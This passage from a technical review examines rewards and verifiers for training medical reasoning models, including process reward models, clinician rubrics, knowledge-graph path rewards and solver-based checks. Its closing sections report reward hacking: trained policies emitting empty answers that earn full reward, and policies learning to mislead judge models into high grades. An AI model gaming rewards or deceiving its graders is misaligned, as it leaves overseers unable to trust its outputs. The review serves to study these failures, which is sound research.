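More examples help somewhat. When Zheng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, including traces with missed safety checks raised recall for those errors by 20.2 percentage points, while the gain for missing prerequisites was 7.4 points. The PRM also wrongly flagged slightly more of the fully correct traces, by 1.6 and 1.3 points respectively. A rubric for the whole trace avoids the labelling problem because a criterion such as "checks kidney function before giving contrast" can fail without pointing to any step, but someone has to anticipate that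 omission.

### From planted errors to real ones

The trained PRM outperformed GPT-5.4, but the comparison was uneven. The PRM was trained on errors produced by the same process as the test errors, while GPT-5.4 saw only an instruction and an example. A fairer comparison would use mistakes that models make on their own, marked by physicians. Zheng and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

The PRM's score might fall when it is used as a reward, because a policy in training produces only model-written traces. In the paper's own checks, the PRM caught 81.3% of the wrong steps in traces based on experts' reasoning but 69.1% in traces written by models, so the lower figure is more relevant for a reward.

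The wording of the planted errors may also have helped the PRM catch them. The instructions for planting overconfident claims specified phrases such as "definitively" and "clearly confirms", which real mistakes may not contain. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only the words of a single step, without the question or neighbouring steps. Its AUC was 0.75 on correct and wrong steps matched for length and position, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The PRM could have learned the same cues, though this result doesn't show that it relies on them.

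A more worrying result came from a check that replaced each question with an unrelated one from the same source but kept the traces. At the usual threshold, 96.7% of the PRM's verdicts stayed the same. Some stability is reasonable, because a false medical fact is false for any patient and a trace often repeats details of the case. But the correct traces now described a different patient from the question, and the PRM still approved nearly all their steps. Even for steps labelled as unsuited to the patient, 96.6% of verdicts didn't change. The PRM seems to judge a trace largely by the trace's own text, which is a serious weakness for catching a missed allergy or a misread lab value.

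The labels have limits as well. When two physicians independently labelled 1,000 cases, they agreed on 84.7% of steps (kappa 0.69). The team also accepted a physician's corrections only if at least two of three language models supported them, and this rule removed about 1,600 of the roughly 15,000 candidate questions. It guards against careless reviewers, but it may also have removed cases where the physician was right and the models were wrong, which would be especially useful for testing a verifier.

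A more practical test is how well the PRM picks good answers. Zheng and colleagues sampled 64 traces per question from each of three models on two medical exam datasets. Weighting each trace's vote by its PRM score raised accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 points over a plain majority vote, and only the largest gain was statistically significant. Choosing the trace with the highest score did worse than the majority vote in five of the six comparisons. Choosing by highest score can favour traces with faults the PRM doesn't detect, and reinforcement learning also pushes a policy towards high scores.

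### Verifiers that look things up

A verifier with access to medical literature can look up facts instead of relying only on its training. Med-PRM retrieves its documents once, before it starts judging. Med-TIV, the verifier in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), can search again whenever a new question comes up during its analysis. Each search returns three passages from about 24 million snippets of research abstracts and textbooks.

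Med-TIV is trained without step labels. It receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches a known label for the whole trace and its output follows the required format. Training skips traces on which all of its attempts earn the same reward, because they provide no learning signal.

The evaluation tested whether Med-TIV could help another model, the generator, answer exam questions. The generator wrote up to 32 traces per question, Med-TIV discarded those it judged faulty, and a vote among the rest decided the answer. The table shows accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

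| Generator | One trace | Majority vote | Vote after Med-TIV's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| AlphaMed-7B (medical) | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

The filter added almost nine points to a plain majority vote for the weakest generator and 0.7 points for the strongest. Med-PRM reached 70.0% with the weakest generator. Med-TIV started from Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 70.9% on MedQA by itself, so some of the larger gain may come from pairing a weak generator with a verifier that knows more medicine.

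Most of the benefit came from training the verifier to give correct verdicts, and search added little. In a separate comparison, a verifier trained by reinforcement learning without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised it to 70.5%. For AlphaMed, search added 1.0 point.

Med-TIV also needs fewer traces. It reached 72.1% with four per question, more than Med-PRM reached with 32. But the number of traces reflects only the generator's work, and each Med-TIV verdict can involve several searches and a long written analysis.

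None of these figures measures error recall. A verifier can improve answer selection by solving the question itself and rejecting traces that reach a different answer. The paper's worked example closely resembles this. A man with bladder cancer loses some of his hearing after chemotherapy, and the trace attributes the loss to a taxane. Med-TIV looks up cisplatin, a standard drug for his cancer, finds that it damages hearing, concludes that the correct option is the one about DNA, and rejects the trace. The verdict is right and the retrieved evidence supports it, but the example doesn't show whether Med-TIV would have rejected an equally false step in a trace that ended with the correct option.

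Literature searches also help with only some errors. A verifier can use a textbook to check whether cisplatin harms hearing, but it needs the patient's record to check whether the potassium level in a trace is correct. Access to the record made the largest difference to the judges in Ghafouri's tests of health-record agents.

### Step rubrics designed by clinicians

FaithMed, from July 2026, rewards good practice at each step instead of asking whether the step is correct. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, trained small models that can search medical literature before answering. Their criteria follow the five stages of evidence-based medicine:

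- Ask: state a precise clinical question.
- Acquire: search for the evidence that would settle it.
- Appraise: judge what the retrieved evidence supports.
- Apply: relate that evidence to the patient.
- Assess: review the conclusion, including its uncertainty and trade-offs.

Clinicians helped write the initial criteria. An automated procedure then reduced 26 of them to 15 by merging those that overlapped, rewriting those that rarely applied, and removing those that almost every trace met or almost every trace failed. A medical expert made the final edits.

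During training, an LLM judge marks each step as meeting or failing the criteria relevant to it. A search step faces questions about the search, for example, and a final answer faces questions about the conclusion. The optimiser compares each step with other steps that the policy took in a similar situation, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final answer:

advantage of a step = advantage of the answer + 0.05 × advantage of the step among similar steps

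Because its weight is so small, the rubric changes the total advantage only slightly. If the answer's advantage is +1 and a step falls 1.5 standard deviations below similar ones, the total is 1 − 0.075 = 0.925, so training still reinforces that poor step. The rubric matters most when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because the answer's advantage is then zero.

*Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) points out that earlier medical methods scored individual steps but summed the scores into one reward for the whole output, or used them to rank outputs, rather than giving each step its own credit. Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks for models with no prior supervised training on example traces.

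| Training reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, search only | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Correct answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Correct answer, rubric score for the whole trace | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Correct answer, rubric score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The step rubrics beat the outcome reward by 6.8 points on the smaller model and 4.7 on the larger one. Scoring the whole trace with the same rubric added at most half a point. A single score for the whole trace has the same credit-assignment problem as an outcome reward.

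However, the gains were uneven. On the 4B model, accuracy on medical calculations rose by 17.5 points, while the average gain on the other six benchmarks was 2.5 points, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points on one of them. The advantage over outcome-only training also shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points when the models had first been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so models may be able to get some of the rubrics' benefit from good examples.

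The traces scored higher on the rubric after training. For the 4B model, the score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 23.3% to 41.4%, and the score for reviewing the conclusion rose from 9.0% to 19.1%. The second score covers uncertainty, premature conclusions and trade-offs, where much clinical nuance lies, and the trained model still met fewer than a fifth of those criteria. Training also rewarded the same criteria used for these scores, so some rise was to be expected.

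Several criteria assess visible writing habits. One is met when the trace names a tempting first diagnosis, gives the clue that weakens it, and switches to a better one. This is good clinical practice, but a policy could learn to fake this revision after it has already settled on an answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may satisfy the criteria while still making unsupported claims. Despite the system's name, the rubric mostly assesses groundedness rather than faithfulness.

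The rubric partly addresses the omission problem, because a criterion can require something to be present. Under one criterion, the search query must keep the detail that would change the answer, such as the patient's age group or kidney failure. Under another, a step fails if it draws a conclusion without stating that the retrieved passages don't address the point. These criteria are general enough to apply to almost any case, so they can't include every check that a particular drug or scan requires.

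The automated pruning may also have removed criteria that matter for safety. It dropped any criterion that more than 95% of the sample traces met, since such a criterion seldom separates one trace from another. If 3% of traces made a dangerous error, the criterion that checks for it would be dropped because the other 97% met it.

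## Do knowledge-graph and logic-based rewards check the logic?

Most of these rewards don't check the logic. The simplest knowledge-graph rewards check only whether a trace names the right entities, regardless of what it says about them. More elaborate ones also compare the relations between those entities, but often against a reference graph extracted from another model's reasoning. A logic solver does check whether a step follows from earlier ones, but a language model first has to translate the step into formal logic and supply any missing premises, and the solver can't check whether the translation and added premises are correct.

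### How a path of facts becomes a reward

The path reward that Kansal and Jha published in January 2026 builds on coverage, the share of a path's entity words that appear in the trace. The full formula is:

path reward = 1.2 × coverage, plus 0.3 if the trace contains at least two path words

total reward = path reward, plus 0.1 for a right answer or minus 1 for a wrong one

The path reward has a maximum of 1.5, and a penalty for repetitive text can reduce it.

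Each triple in a path counts as one hop. A language model wrote 24,660 training questions from paths of one to three hops. Kansal and Jha first trained Qwen3 14B to imitate reasoning traces for 19,660 of them, then used GRPO with the path reward on the other 5,000. They tested the trained model on 3,675 questions of two to five hops, so the four- and five-hop questions needed more steps than any in training.

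The model answered 83.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 76.0% for a version that had only imitated traces, using the full training set. Its lead was 7.5% on four-hop questions and 11.1% on five-hop questions, where it reached 89.3%. Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward taught the model to combine facts. But this comparison doesn't separate the path reward from reinforcement learning in general. Their tests on an 8-billion-parameter model do:

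| Reward after imitation training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.9% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Answer only, no penalty for wrong answers | 79.5% |
| Answer only, with a penalty for wrong answers | 79.5% |
| Path and answer, no penalty | 68.0% |
| Path and answer, with a penalty | 82.2% |

Rewarding the answer alone produced about three-quarters of the total gain, and the path reward added 2.7 points. The test is large enough that the choice of questions is unlikely to explain that gap. But training looks unstable. Without the penalty for wrong answers, adding the path reward lowered accuracy by more than 11 points, and the paper reports only one score for each setting. It also doesn't break down the answer-only scores by number of hops, so the path reward's contribution on four- and five-hop questions is unknown.

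The test questions came from the same graph as the training questions. Memorised paths don't seem to explain the result, since only 1% of test questions repeated a full three-hop chain from training, and accuracy didn't rise with overlap. But the model may have learned which associations this graph tends to contain. Questions from another source would be a better test of its reasoning.

### The weaker evidence against similarity and "thinking quality"

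Kansal and Jha also tried two other rewards for the trace and judged both worse than the path reward. One was Jaccard similarity, the number of words the trace shares with a reference trace divided by the number of distinct words across both traces. The other scored "thinking quality".

In runs without imitation training, adding a similarity reward to the answer reward scored slightly higher than adding the path reward with 5,000 questions (68.0% to 67.5%) and with 10,000 (65.7% to 64.2%). With the full set, adding the path reward scored higher (68.4% to 65.8%). Rewarding the answer alone beat both combinations at every size.

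The paper has no separate result for the thinking-quality reward, which appears only in runs that combined every reward. One of those runs fell to 55.2% after imitation training. Half of the thinking-quality score was for a trace longer than 20 characters, 30% was for words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% was for numbered lists. Because the reward checked only length, wording and formatting, its failure is not evidence against a judge that evaluates the argument.

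### What the coverage formula can't distinguish

Suppose the path is a single triple, (oxandrolone, contraindicated in, pregnancy). Oxandrolone is an anabolic steroid. The table applies the published constants to four made-up traces, before any repetition penalty.

| Trace | Coverage | Total reward, right answer | Total reward, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oxandrolone is contraindicated in pregnancy." | 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
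| "Oxandrolone is safe in pregnancy." | 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| "Oxandrolone, pregnancy." | 1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| "Anabolic steroids can harm a fetus." | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

The formula gives a dangerous falsehood the same reward as the truth, and it gives no reward for a true statement that is worded differently. As in the imaging experiment, the answer term can catch a reversed fact only when the reversal changes the answer.

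A wrong answer with full coverage earns more (0.5) than a right answer with none (0.1). This reversal should be uncommon, because most traces will repeat at least two path words from the question or its options. With a path of four words, a right answer that mentions two of them earns 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.0, well above anything a wrong answer can earn.

The more common problem arises when both answers are right. Kansal and Jha sampled only two outputs per question. With two unequal rewards, the standard GRPO formula always gives advantages of +1 and −1, however small the gap. The trace with one more path word therefore gets the full +1, even if it is less accurate.

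The paper's appendix describes a stricter procedure, in which a program extracts triples from the trace and checks them against the path. This procedure would distinguish "contraindicated" from "safe" if it compared relations. But the formula and constants in the main text are for the word-counting version.

A deeper difficulty is that a model can reach the right answer without mentioning everything on the path behind the question, as one of the paper's sample answers shows. The question describes a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, who is losing weight during chemotherapy and whose doctor is considering treatment to build muscle. The correct option is the risk that anabolic steroids pose to a pregnancy. The model chooses this option, but its trace mentions neither brain neoplasms nor hydroxycarbamide, a cancer drug, which are both on the question's five-hop path.

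The trace was arguably right to leave them out, because the need for contraception follows from the steroid's risks and the patient's age and sex, and has nothing to do with brain tumours. A path through a graph shows that its entities are connected, but not that each fact supports the conclusion. The trace also describes the 17-year-old as "not yet of childbearing age", an error that coverage can't detect.

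Many of these rewards count terms. In *Beyond N-grams*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reward a radiology report for each term it contains from a fixed list of medical keywords, up to a cap. The keyword count would treat "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" alike, so they combine it with an LLM judge that looks for contradictions.

### Rewards that compare relations and chains

In *MedCEG*, Mu, Gu and colleagues (2025) keep more of the structure. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write reasoning for difficult cases and accepted it only if the answer was correct. Three other models extracted triples from the reasoning, and a triple entered the graph if at least two of them found it. A program then kept the part of the graph leading to the conclusion and removed shortcuts. For example, if the graph contained A → B → C, the program deleted any direct link from A to C.

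During training, a language model extracts triples from the policy's trace in the same way. The reward for reasoning has three terms:

- Node coverage is the best-match similarity score from the imaging experiment, applied to entities instead of sentences.
- Structural correctness is the share of reference triples that the trace contains.
- Chain completeness is the share of reference triples in the largest connected group that the trace reproduces.

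Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R3*, also extract a graph from each trace. They add the cosine similarity of the whole trace to the overlap in entities and relations, then add a score for multi-step paths. For paths of each length, they divide the number that the trace shares with the reference by the number of distinct paths in either. Longer paths get more weight:

path score = (1 × overlap of one-step paths + 2 × overlap of two-step paths + … + K × overlap of K-step paths) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + K)

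K is the length of the longest path in the trace or in the reference, whichever is shorter.

Suppose the reference joins four entities with three links: furosemide, a diuretic, causes potassium loss; potassium loss leads to low blood potassium; and low blood potassium can cause an abnormal heart rhythm. The table shows scores for four made-up traces. The scores count each entity as one word for coverage and assume exact matches.

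| Trace | Entity coverage | MedCEG structure | MedCEG chain | Med-R3 path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three links | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First two links only | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| First and last links, middle one missing | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The four entities in a list, with no links | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both newer designs give a low score to the bare list, which gets full marks for coverage. MedCEG's chain term also lowers the third trace's score for its gap, but Med-R3's path score ranks that broken chain above the second trace's unbroken one. The second trace has a two-step path, so K is 2 and the score is (1 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2) ÷ 3 = 0.56. The third trace has only one-step paths, so K is 1 and the missing longer paths don't lower its score.

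Neither design fully checks the relations. MedCEG accepts a relation if its cosine similarity with the reference relation is above a threshold. Embeddings often place opposites close together, so "causes" might match "prevents". MedCEG's chain term also ignores the direction of the links. All three of its reward terms measure how much of the reference the trace reproduces, so they don't penalise false extra claims. Med-R3's overlap scores penalise extra claims equally, whether they are true or false.

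*Lung-R1* (2026), a model for diagnosing lung disease, instead extracts each medical claim from the trace and grades it as fully, partly or not supported by evidence from a knowledge graph. This grade makes up a quarter of the reward, another quarter depends on the relations and their direction, and the remaining half depends on the diagnosis. Adding a false claim therefore lowers the reward, but so does adding a true claim that the graph doesn't contain.

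The source of the graph matters too. Kansal and Jha's paths come from a curated medical vocabulary, but MedCEG's graphs come from Gemini's reasoning and Med-R3's from DeepSeek-R1's, so any mistake in that reasoning becomes part of the standard. Mu and colleagues compared a sample of Gemini's reasoning with the published case reports behind it and found that the reasoning contained about 82% of the key evidence on average. They warn that a flawed graph could reinforce incorrect reasoning.

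The two projects got different results from ablations, which remove one part of the reward at a time. In MedCEG, removing the chain term lowered accuracy the most, by 1.97 points on familiar benchmarks and 1.31 on others. In Med-R3, average accuracy fell from 56.0% to 52.6% without the term for overlap in entities and relations, but only to 54.3% without the path score. Naming the right entities and relations seems to have helped Med-R3 more than connecting them, perhaps because of how its path score treats broken chains.

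These ablations measure final answers, so they don't show which reward detects more errors. Mu and colleagues also had three LLM judges grade the reasoning behind correct answers. MedCEG scored 8.64 overall, compared with 7.89 for the next best model. On a sample, the judges' scores fell within half a point of human experts' scores 73.6% of the time. This is decent evidence that MedCEG's traces look better, but an average grade doesn't show how many false steps remain.

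### Overlap of medical concepts

An ontology is a controlled vocabulary that gives each concept an identifier. In the Unified Medical Language System, "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" share one, while "heparin" and "warfarin" have different ones. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, use these identifiers to avoid the synonym problem in word counting:

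concept overlap = 2 × number of shared concepts ÷ (concepts in the response + concepts in the reference)

If the reference contains ceftriaxone and meningitis, and the response adds penicillin G, the overlap is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8. Unlike coverage, this formula penalises additions. But "do not give ceftriaxone for meningitis" would still score 1, and Tanna and Jindal acknowledge that a response with the right entities in a nonsensical order would score well. The reference is the text of the correct answer rather than an expert's reasoning, so this reward is closer to an outcome reward than to a check of the trace.

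The full reward weights concept overlap at 0.3, an LLM judge at 0.6, and a penalty for padding and repetition at 0.1. On 500 exam questions, a small model reached 70.0% exact matches with the full reward, 66.7% without concept overlap and 59.2% without the judge. The 3.3-point gain from concept overlap was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Some noise is inevitable because the program that identifies concepts has a precision of 0.78 and misses about a third of them (recall 0.67).

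The judge's part of the formula, as published, is also flawed. The judge gives a probability for each score from 0 to 5, and the reward is higher when those probabilities are more concentrated, no matter which score they concentrate on. A response that the judge was certain deserved 0 would therefore get the maximum reward. If the training code used this formula, the ablation is weak evidence about how concept overlap compares with a sensible judge.

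### Poor transfer from judging paths to diagnosis

Another approach is to train a language model to judge the paths. In *Brittleness and Promise*, Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a hospital patient's progress note and ten paths from a medical knowledge graph, and asked them to pick the only path that ended at a diagnosis the patient had. The researchers scored answers by word overlap with the correct path, on a scale of 0 to 100.

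Qwen2.5-7B improved from 18.8 to 85.0 after imitation training and GRPO. But when Khatwani and colleagues asked the trained model to list patients' diagnoses, it scored 13.0, down from 21.1 before any training. Versions trained with other methods scored higher, up to 21.7. On diagnostic exam questions, the best versions of three models scored 1.2, 12.8 and 12.3 points higher than the untrained models, though two of the untrained models had scored below 45%.

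The labels may be part of the explanation. A path counted as correct if it ended at one of the patient's diagnoses, whether or not its steps made clinical sense, so the model could succeed by guessing the diagnosis and matching it to the end of a path. Scoring was also strict about wording. In a related task, a model completed a path with "Hyperkalemia", and the scorer marked it wrong because the graph calls the same condition "K excess".

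Khatwani and colleagues' result shows that a high score on choosing paths is little evidence of diagnostic skill. It doesn't show that their path judge would fail as a reward for another model, because they did not use it that way. Kansal and Jha attribute the poor transfer to the lack of a curriculum that teaches models to combine facts, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to confirm that.

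### Checking each step with a solver

None of these rewards tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, do this with Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. VeriCoT processes each step of a trace as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula. If several attempts fail, the step is marked untranslatable.
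2. Z3 checks whether the formula contradicts the statements accepted so far. If it does, the step fails.
3. Z3 checks whether the formula follows from those statements. If it does, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, the language model proposes premises from the source text or common sense. The step passes if it follows once they are added, and fails as "ungrounded" if it doesn't.

An LLM judge can then check whether the premises are acceptable.

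A made-up example shows how much depends on the premises. A patient with sinusitis is allergic to penicillin, and a trace states that amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, is suitable for this patient.

| Premises given to the solver | Solver's result |
|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to penicillin. Amoxicillin is a penicillin. No penicillin is suitable for a patient with this allergy. | Contradiction |
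| The same, without "Amoxicillin is a penicillin" | Neither follows nor contradicts |
| The patient has sinusitis. Amoxicillin is suitable for anyone with sinusitis. | Follows |

The solver is correct in all three cases. The recommendation passes in the last case because a premise is false and the allergy is missing. VeriCoT starts with no accepted statements and looks for premises that support each step, so clinical details that the trace ignores, such as an allergy, may never reach the solver.

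Translation can also weaken a fact. In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. For 2023, this premise only limits Charlie's age to 18 or less, so it is compatible with the claim "Charlie is at most 15," although Feng and colleagues write that the claim would contradict it. Z3 would find that the claim doesn't follow, but finding a contradiction would require a lower limit on Charlie's age.

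A solver is better suited to checking calculations, within the same limits. It could catch a trace that records a patient's age as 80 and then applies the points for people under 75. But it would accept the sodium calculation with the wrong coefficient if the language model supplied that equation as a premise, because the arithmetic is correct.

Diagnosis is harder to express this way. Fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray make pneumonia likely but don't prove it. For the diagnosis to follow logically, the language model would need a false premise such as "everyone with these findings has pneumonia". A strict check may therefore reject sound clinical judgement or accept it based on a false premise.

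### Results on biomedical questions

Feng and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traces on logic puzzles, tax law and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with research abstracts as the source text. They report how many traces passed and how many of those had correct answers. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Questions | Traces that passed | Correct answers among passes | Correct answers among failures |
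|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 60.8% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 78.8% |
| Biomedical | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80.5% |

On logic puzzles, passing was a strong sign that the answer was right. On biomedical questions, passing made a difference of less than four points, and three-quarters of the traces failed. Many of those failures probably reflect gaps in the translation or premises rather than bad reasoning. The most common type of failure across the tests was "ungrounded", which means only that the system didn't find enough support for a step.

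The experiment had no labels for wrong steps, so VeriCoT's error recall is unknown. An LLM judge found that the source text supported 87.3% of the biomedical premises attributed to it.

The solver's verdicts can also guide training. Feng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate traces that had passed, then to prefer passing traces over failing ones for the same question. On the biomedical questions, this second stage raised the share of traces that passed from 22.9% to 26.8% but did not improve accuracy, which went from 79.7% to 79.4%.

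### Formal logic in medicine

Medical researchers used automated logic long before language models, mainly to check the rules that doctors or software follow. *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (2008) translated part of a guideline for type 2 diabetes into first-order logic. *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT* (Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos, 2019) automatically translated the rules of clinical decision software and verified them with Z3. Both sets of rules were already written down and fairly structured, which makes them easier to translate than a free-form trace.

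*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a system that applies guidelines to individual patients. It uses language models to turn each guideline into conditions and exclusions, and each patient's conversation into separate claims. A fixed program then marks every condition as supported, contradicted, both or unknown. This lets VerClin distinguish a missing kidney test from a normal one, which similarity scores and word counts don't do.

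The program's rules still involve a clinical choice, since they block a guideline when an exclusion is confirmed but not when it is unknown. For example, a guideline recommending a contrast scan except in kidney failure would still match a patient whose kidney function nobody had tested. Language models acting as specialists then review the matches and could reject this one.

VerClin scored 50.4 on the hard version of HealthBench, compared with 45.7 for the same answering model with ordinary text retrieval. Fan and colleagues caution that they built the guidelines from benchmark material and refined the system on failures from the same benchmarks, so the scores don't show how it would perform on new cases.

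VerClin applies its logic before the answering model writes anything. The model receives the matching guidance as instructions, and no program checks whether its answer follows them. A reward could apply the same exclusions to a finished trace, but a language model would first have to translate that trace correctly. As of early December 2026, VeriCoT's biomedical experiment appears to be the closest published work to training a medical model on a solver's verdicts.

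## What happens when a model is trained on these rewards?

A checker's score on a fixed test poorly predicts how well it will work as a reward. In experiments from 2026, some checkers gave full reward to blank answers, some gave nearly every output the same score, and training on others produced models whose outputs those checkers scored incorrectly. Other rewards improved answers, but often by only a few points. Most of these studies trained each version only once.

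### Why a good checker can be a poor reward

A fixed test contains outputs collected before training. Suppose a policy writes a certain kind of empty answer once in 1,000 outputs, and the checker gives such answers full marks. On a test of 1,000 typical outputs, this flaw lowers the checker's accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

Training can amplify the same flaw. Suppose GRPO samples eight outputs for a hard question. Seven are real attempts that fail, and the eighth is the empty answer. The rewards are seven zeros and a one, so the empty answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each real attempt gets −0.38. Training then makes the empty answer more likely, so it appears in more groups and may eventually replace most real answers. Reinforcement learning in effect searches for outputs that the checker overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the reward rises without any improvement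 in what it was meant to measure.

### Empty answers that earned full reward

In *MediX-R1*, Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about medical images in free text. They compared several rewards on one backbone, Qwen2.5-VL. The embedding reward was 1 if the answer's cosine similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise. For the judge reward, a 4-billion-parameter language model gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer matched the reference. The full version also rewarded the policy for naming the type of image, such as X-ray or MRI. Every version included a small reward for correct format.

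| Reward | Text questions | Image questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.675 | 0.376 | 0.570 |
| Text matching | 0.660 | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| Embedding | 0.640 | 0.409 | 0.558 |
| Judge | 0.666 | 0.400 | 0.572 |
| Judge and embedding | 0.686 | 0.410 | 0.589 |
| Judge, embedding and image type | 0.687 | 0.431 | 0.597 |

Training on the embedding reward alone made the model slightly worse overall, and training on the judge alone barely changed it. Combining the two worked better, but the gaps are small. Varying the weights on the judge and the embedding moved the overall score between 0.579 and 0.589, and the team kept the best split. That range is wider than the 0.008 gained by adding the image type, although most of that gain came on image questions, as one would expect.

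The table also favors the simpler rewards, because the team took each model from a point in training before reward hacking began. Once it began, one policy answered a question about an arrow in an image with a single hyphen and received an embedding reward of 1, although the correct answer was "renal artery". Another answer was a sentence with a placeholder in place of the organ's name. The judge accepted it, even though the judge's instructions included the correct answer, "lung". The judge may have filled in the blank from the reference.

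The embedding and judge rewards in MediX-R1 score only the final answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether scoring the reasoning helps. Doctors who reviewed a sample found the reasoning acceptable in 92.4% of cases, although no reward had assessed its content. They compared it with another medical model's reasoning, not the untrained backbone's, so its quality may not be a result of the training.

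### Judges that reason before grading

A judge that reasons before it grades might be harder to fool. The most detailed test of this idea is a general study, not a medical one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated scores from 0 to 9 given by a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true quality of an output. They trained smaller judges to reproduce this reference judge's scores, then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. The reference judge did not score the policies during training, so its scores would show whether a policy did well only with its own judge.

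The non-reasoning judges gave a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. The policies were three general models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score from those judges. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the decline but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either.

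During training with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's scores kept rising, fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policies had learned to mislead judges about whether a response deserved a high grade, rather than to give better answers. One policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, did this consistently across the 100 or so outputs the team inspected.

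The same approach also fooled a judge from outside the experiment. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, the Llama policy scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Liu and colleagues tried several times to counter the trick by rewriting the reference judge's instructions, but failed.

A likely explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning also learns to make similar mistakes, so the two tend to overrate the same outputs. Consistent with this, 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges that were not trained on the reference judge's reasoning did no better than non-reasoning ones, and the policies' reference scores fell again.

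This is a problem for medical studies that use related language models for reward and evaluation. MediX-R1 used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge for training and a 14-billion-parameter one for testing. Replacing the testing judge with GPT-5.1 changed MediX-R1's scores by only about 0.005, which is reassuring, but the GPT-4.1 result shows that switching judges doesn't always expose the problem. Reading a sample of outputs is an easy extra check.

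Medical judges may be harder to mislead in this way, because many have a reference answer or the patient's record. The judges in the general study saw only the request and the response.

### Equal test scores, different policies

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each small judge agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does. The table shows alpha multiplied by 100.

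| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, imitates the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High, through misleading outputs |
| 4B, imitates the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High, through misleading outputs |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |

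The 14B judge with rubrics and the 8B judge that imitated the reference judge's reasoning looked equal on the fixed test, but training on them produced very different policies. The last two judges in the table also had almost the same agreement with experts, but their training results were opposite. Agreement with experts is the usual evidence for a medical judge, but a developer who relied on it here could not have predicted these differences.

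The reference judge generated a set of rubrics for each request, and the small judge still gave a single overall score. The experiment therefore does not test rewards that, like HealthBench's scoring, add up a separate verdict for each criterion.

Judges that reasoned more provided better rewards but took more compute to run. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before grading led to more severe reward hacking than one that wrote about 200, and neither worked as well as the judge that wrote about 980. In the main experiments, running the reasoning judges took as many GPUs as training the policy.

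### Medical checkers that give no signal or too much

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, studied a policy that searches medical literature before answering. A checker splits the answer into claims and labels each one as supported, contradicted or neither ("neutral"), based on the retrieved passages. The reward is:

checker score = average over the claims of +1 if supported, 0 if neutral and −1.5 if contradicted, each multiplied by the checker's confidence

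reward = answer score × (1 + checker score) − any penalty for bad format

The first checker was Meditron, a medical language model with 8 billion parameters, which chose among the labels by their probabilities. It labelled at least 97% of the claims neutral. A neutral claim counts as zero, so nearly every answer score was multiplied by 1. The model being trained with GRPO could still learn from the answer score, but it learned nothing about whether the evidence supported the claims. Ji and colleagues report that Meditron is accurate on tests with a balanced mix of labels.

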